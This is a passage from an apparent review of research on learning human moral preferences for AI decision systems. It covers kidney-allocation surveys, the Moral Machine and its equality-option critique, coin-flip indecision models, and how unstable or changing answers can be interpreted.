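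In the larger survey, Keswani and colleagues split people at the median on two measures, the stability of their answers and the stability of the models fitted to them. Models trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both. In three of four tests, errors for the unstable group also became more frequent as time passed after training. A system built on such answers could therefore have good average accuracy but predict poorly for people who find these decisions hard.

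### How people say they decide

A model can also be wrong because people don't always decide by adding up weights. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people in the United States about kidney allocation. Ten used thresholds or otherwise didn't count every unit of a feature equally.

Some people, for instance, cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. Suppose that having either one or two children adds 1 to a patient's priority. A linear model fitted to patients with zero, one and two children gives each child a weight of 0.5. It therefore underestimates the effect of the first child and wrongly gives patients with two children higher priority than patients with one.

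For some participants, the weight of one feature depended on another. Two thought dependents mattered only if they were young, or if the patient was young enough to have young children. A weighted sum with one fixed weight for dependents can't represent this.

One participant looked at years of life gained first, and considered dependents only if the years were close. A rule like this can produce preferences that no scoring system can reproduce. In this invented example, a participant treats differences of less than three years as unimportant:

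| Patient | Years gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 |
| B | 18 | 1 |
| C | 16 | 2 |

She prefers B to A and C to B because the years gained are close in each pair, so she decides by dependents. But A would gain four years more than C, so she prefers A to C. Any set of scores that puts C above B and B above A must also put C above A. The model will therefore treat at least one of her answers as a mistake, although she followed her rule each time.

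Weighted sums may still be useful. When the interviewers showed participants five strategies, many said that assigning weights and adding them up was closest to their own, though they could give only relative weights. Some also confused describing their own strategy with recommending a policy. The interviews show which rules people believe they follow, but not whether those rules would predict their choices better than weighted sums. To find out, researchers could fit both kinds of model to part of each person's answers and test them on the rest.

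### The missing option in the Moral Machine

The way researchers ask a question can distort people's answers, even if they would answer the same way every time. The Moral Machine was an online experiment in which millions of people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Its results suggested that people wanted cars to favour women over men, the young over the old and people of high status over people of low status. But participants had to choose one group and had no option to treat both groups equally.

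Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain whom an autonomous vehicle should save, and randomly assigned them to answer with or without an option to treat people equally. Without that option, 87.7% chose to save women rather than men, but when it was available, 97.9% chose to treat men and women equally.

These results are consistent, because a forced choice records which way a person leans, even if only slightly. If most people would favor women only when they had to choose, the forced question would produce a large majority for women. A designer who treated that majority as a demand to favor women would build a car that few people wanted.

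In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, who ran the Moral Machine, object to the wording of the options. The first two mentioned killing, while the equality option did not. It could just as accurately have said that the car should kill children and elderly people indiscriminately.

Bigman and Gray had partly addressed this in a second study with 843 Americans. The equality option now said that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Still, 92.6% of people chose it for gender, 88.8% for fitness and 84.7% for status. But as Awad and colleagues note, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. When the choice was between people who obey the law and people who break it, equality lost its majority, and 53.1% wanted to spare the law-abiding. The wording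 therefore affects how popular equality appears, but it doesn't explain the large majorities on gender, fitness and status.

In a third study, 89.9% of 993 people preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of lives at stake, to one that also considered age, gender and status. This result supports the general point but is weak evidence about any single feature, because the study didn't offer a car that considered age but not status.

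Awad and colleagues also argue that Moral Machine users could have ignored age by deciding on another difference, since the groups always differed in at least two ways. If most users had done this, age would have had almost no effect on the results. This is a fair defence of the averages, but it doesn't help an individual who wants to say that age should never count, because nobody could distinguish her answers from those of someone who cares about age but cared more about something else in those accidents.

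### What a coin flip means

An equality option lets people reject a criterion. An undecided option lets them decline to choose between two particular people. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, put 15 kidney choices to two groups and let one of them answer "flip a coin". The table counts votes for the patient who was more popular in each pair and for the other patient:

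| Group | More popular patient | Other patient | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose (60 people) | 751 (83%) | 149 (17%) | – |
| Could flip a coin (62 people) | 581 (62%) | 74 (8%) | 275 (30%) |

When people had to choose between the patients, the popular patient received 83% of the votes. A designer might discard the coin flips, which gives that patient 89%, or count each flip as half a vote for each patient, which gives 77%. Both differences from 83% are statistically significant.

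If the groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the coin flips would have to go to the popular patient to produce the 83%. Many people who chose the coin therefore seem to have leaned towards one patient but not considered this a good enough reason to decide. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. When forced to choose, participants overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, but most preferred a coin flip when it was an option. A system trained on the forced choices would always rank a patient lower for the fourth drink.

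A second experiment looked at why people flip coins. The researchers fitted several explanations to the answers of 106 people who had chosen to flip a coin at least once. The best fit for 29 people was that they flipped when the patients' claims were too similar. For 22, it was that both patients had strong claims, and for eight, that neither did. Strangely, for 11 people it was that one patient had a much stronger claim. A neural network fitted best for another 30, but its fit doesn't show why they flipped.

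These labels are too uncertain to use for individuals. The researchers fitted each model to only 20 answers, and even the better explanations typically gave a person's remaining answers a probability of about 43%, compared with 33% for guessing at random among three options.

A participant's reason for choosing the coin flip affects what the system should do. If two patients have equal claims, a lottery may be fair. If a participant doesn't want to be responsible for the decision, she may want a doctor to make it. Some people in the kidney interviews wanted more information, which a lottery would not provide. A survey could replace the single coin button with "their claims are equal", "someone else should decide" and "I need to know more".

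### From answers to behaviour

All these tests compare answers with other answers. Nobody in the kidney studies gave away a kidney, and Awad and colleagues note that nobody could yet observe how buyers of self-driving cars would choose. A person could give the same hypothetical answer every time and still act differently when a real decision requires her to give something up.

People's answers change when they imagine having something to lose. In four experiments reported in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (Mayer, Bell and Buchner, 2021), participants judged car accidents as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. Their role strongly affected what they wanted the car to do. They tended to protect themselves even when the other option would clearly save more people, though less so as more lives were at stake. A fifth experiment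 found no sign that a wish to look good had distorted the answers.

Allocation surveys usually ask people to judge as observers. These results suggest that a patient on a waiting list might answer differently, but imagining a role differs from being in it. Virtual reality makes the situation more vivid, and *How does the method change what we measure?* compares it with text surveys for traffic dilemmas. Since nobody gets hurt in either format, a difference between the answers can't show which format better predicts real behaviour.

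For smaller stakes, researchers could run a simple, direct test by asking people to divide $100 between a food pantry in a poor area and one that has waited longer for a donation. They would tell a random half that the pantries will receive the money, and the other half that the choice is hypothetical. If the first group gave the poorer area $50 on average and the second gave it $65, the hypothetical question would overstate giving to the poorer area by $15. To learn whether individuals do what they say they would, the researchers would also have to ask the same people both questions.

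People's behaviour doesn't always reflect their values better than their statements do. Employees of the Pittsburgh food charity, for example, may have chosen convenient recipients more because they lacked time than because they didn't care about need. Designers should therefore find out what prevented people from doing what they said before correcting their stated preferences to match their behaviour.

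### Noise, learning or a change of values

Suppose a participant chooses patient A on Monday and patient B the following week. Her answer may be noise, she may have learned what she thinks by answering the questions, or her values may have changed. Each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | Two answers in the same session | Answers over many sessions | When she sees both answers |
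|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Differ about as often as answers from different weeks | Go back and forth | Calls one a slip, or finds the choice too close |
| Learning | Differ mostly at the start | Settle down | Prefers the later answer and can say what she had missed |
| Changed values | Usually agree | Switch and stay switched | Stands by the new answer, and says the old one was right for her then |

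The first column gives researchers a baseline. If answers differ 20% of the time within a session and 20% of the time two weeks apart, there is no sign of lasting change. If the figures are 5% and 20%, something besides momentary noise has changed. Both kidney studies that repeated questions within a session collected the answers needed for this comparison.

It is often impossible to tell from choices alone why a person's answers changed. In the larger survey, the people whose answers and models were most stable gradually relied on fewer features. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people may have become tired, in which case a system should ignore the change, or may have worked out what mattered most to them, in which case the system should follow it. One could test this with a much shorter session after a long break. People who had been tired would be expected to consider more features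 again, while those who had worked out what mattered most would be expected to keep their simpler rule and be able to defend it.

Among the least stable people, the cumulative change in the features' estimated importance rose strongly from session to session, with a correlation of 0.74. But a cumulative total can never fall, and it would also rise for someone answering at random, so the increase is poor evidence that these people were revising their views.

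Conversations provide clearer evidence of learning. While explaining themselves, four of the 20 people in the kidney interviews changed their minds about whether a feature mattered. One first said that a patient's future working hours shouldn't count, then decided they indicated quality of life after the transplant. The interviewer's questions may have prompted some of these changes, but the participants could at least explain them.

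None of these studies lasted long enough to show much about lasting changes of values, which may take years. A temporary compromise could also be mistaken for a lasting change. Tzeng and Dignum describe an employee who values honesty but follows an instruction to withhold information from a client during negotiations. They argue, without data of their own, that people tend to return to their values after such compromises. Researchers who asked this employee about honesty before and during the negotiations might record a change of values, and they would need to ask again afterwards to find out whether it was temporary.

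A long-term study would also have to record participants' factual beliefs, because someone who learns that older patients do well after a transplant may start choosing them without changing her values.

Technical fixes for inconsistent answers work only if they match the cause of the inconsistency. Giving more weight to recent answers suits someone who has learned or whose values have changed, but if someone is getting tired, it favours their worst answers. Averaging all the answers reduces noise, but it mixes the old and new views of someone who has changed her mind.

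### How well the remedies worked

Repeating questions worked well for finding people whose answers a model would predict poorly, and it can also improve the record of their preferences. If someone favours one patient 86% of the time and her answers vary independently, the majority of three answers will match her usual choice 95% of the time. But repetition takes more of participants' time, and only 132 people in the larger kidney study completed all five sessions with valid answers, so it makes sense to repeat only the questions where the choice is close.

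Asking people to confirm an answer right after giving it changed few answers. In the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues, a window showed who was about to get the kidney and let participants go back. They went back in fewer than 2% of trials, even on the divisive pairs, where 12% to 14% of their answers went against their usual choice. Participants evidently didn't see most of these answers as mistakes at the time.

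People chose the undecided option for almost a third of their answers, so it removed many choices they would have made only under pressure. Models that allowed for indecision also described many people better than a standard logistic model did. But McElfresh and colleagues did not test whether these answers were more stable, or whether people would stand by them later. Some participants may have chosen the undecided option to avoid thinking.

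The Moral Machine provides a large test of inferred preferences because it showed them to users. After 13 decisions, users could open a page with nine sliders, each set to a rough estimate of how much they cared about a feature such as age or status. They could move any slider, and the midpoint meant equal treatment. Over 99% of the users who saw the page, 585,531 people, moved at least one slider.

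This doesn't mean that nearly all the estimates were wrong. Thirteen choices are very few for estimating nine preferences, and even a small correction counted as a move. After the corrections, the sliders still showed strong preferences for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and pedestrians crossing legally. For gender and fitness, the most common position was equal treatment, which agrees with Bigman and Gray.

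The two methods give different results on age. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted the car to treat children and elderly people equally, though the study's wording may have made equality too attractive. The slider results may also be biased, because many users' sliders would have started on the side of the young and people may have left them near that position. Starting the sliders at the midpoint for a random half of users would show how much the starting position affected the results.

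This remedy worked most clearly for status. Users' choices had favoured people of high status, but the slider's most common final position was equal treatment. Awad and colleagues see the preference for high status as a bias that people would not want a car to act on, a mismatch like the one over race in the study of defendants. The slider's starting position can't explain the result, because it would have pulled the answers towards high status.
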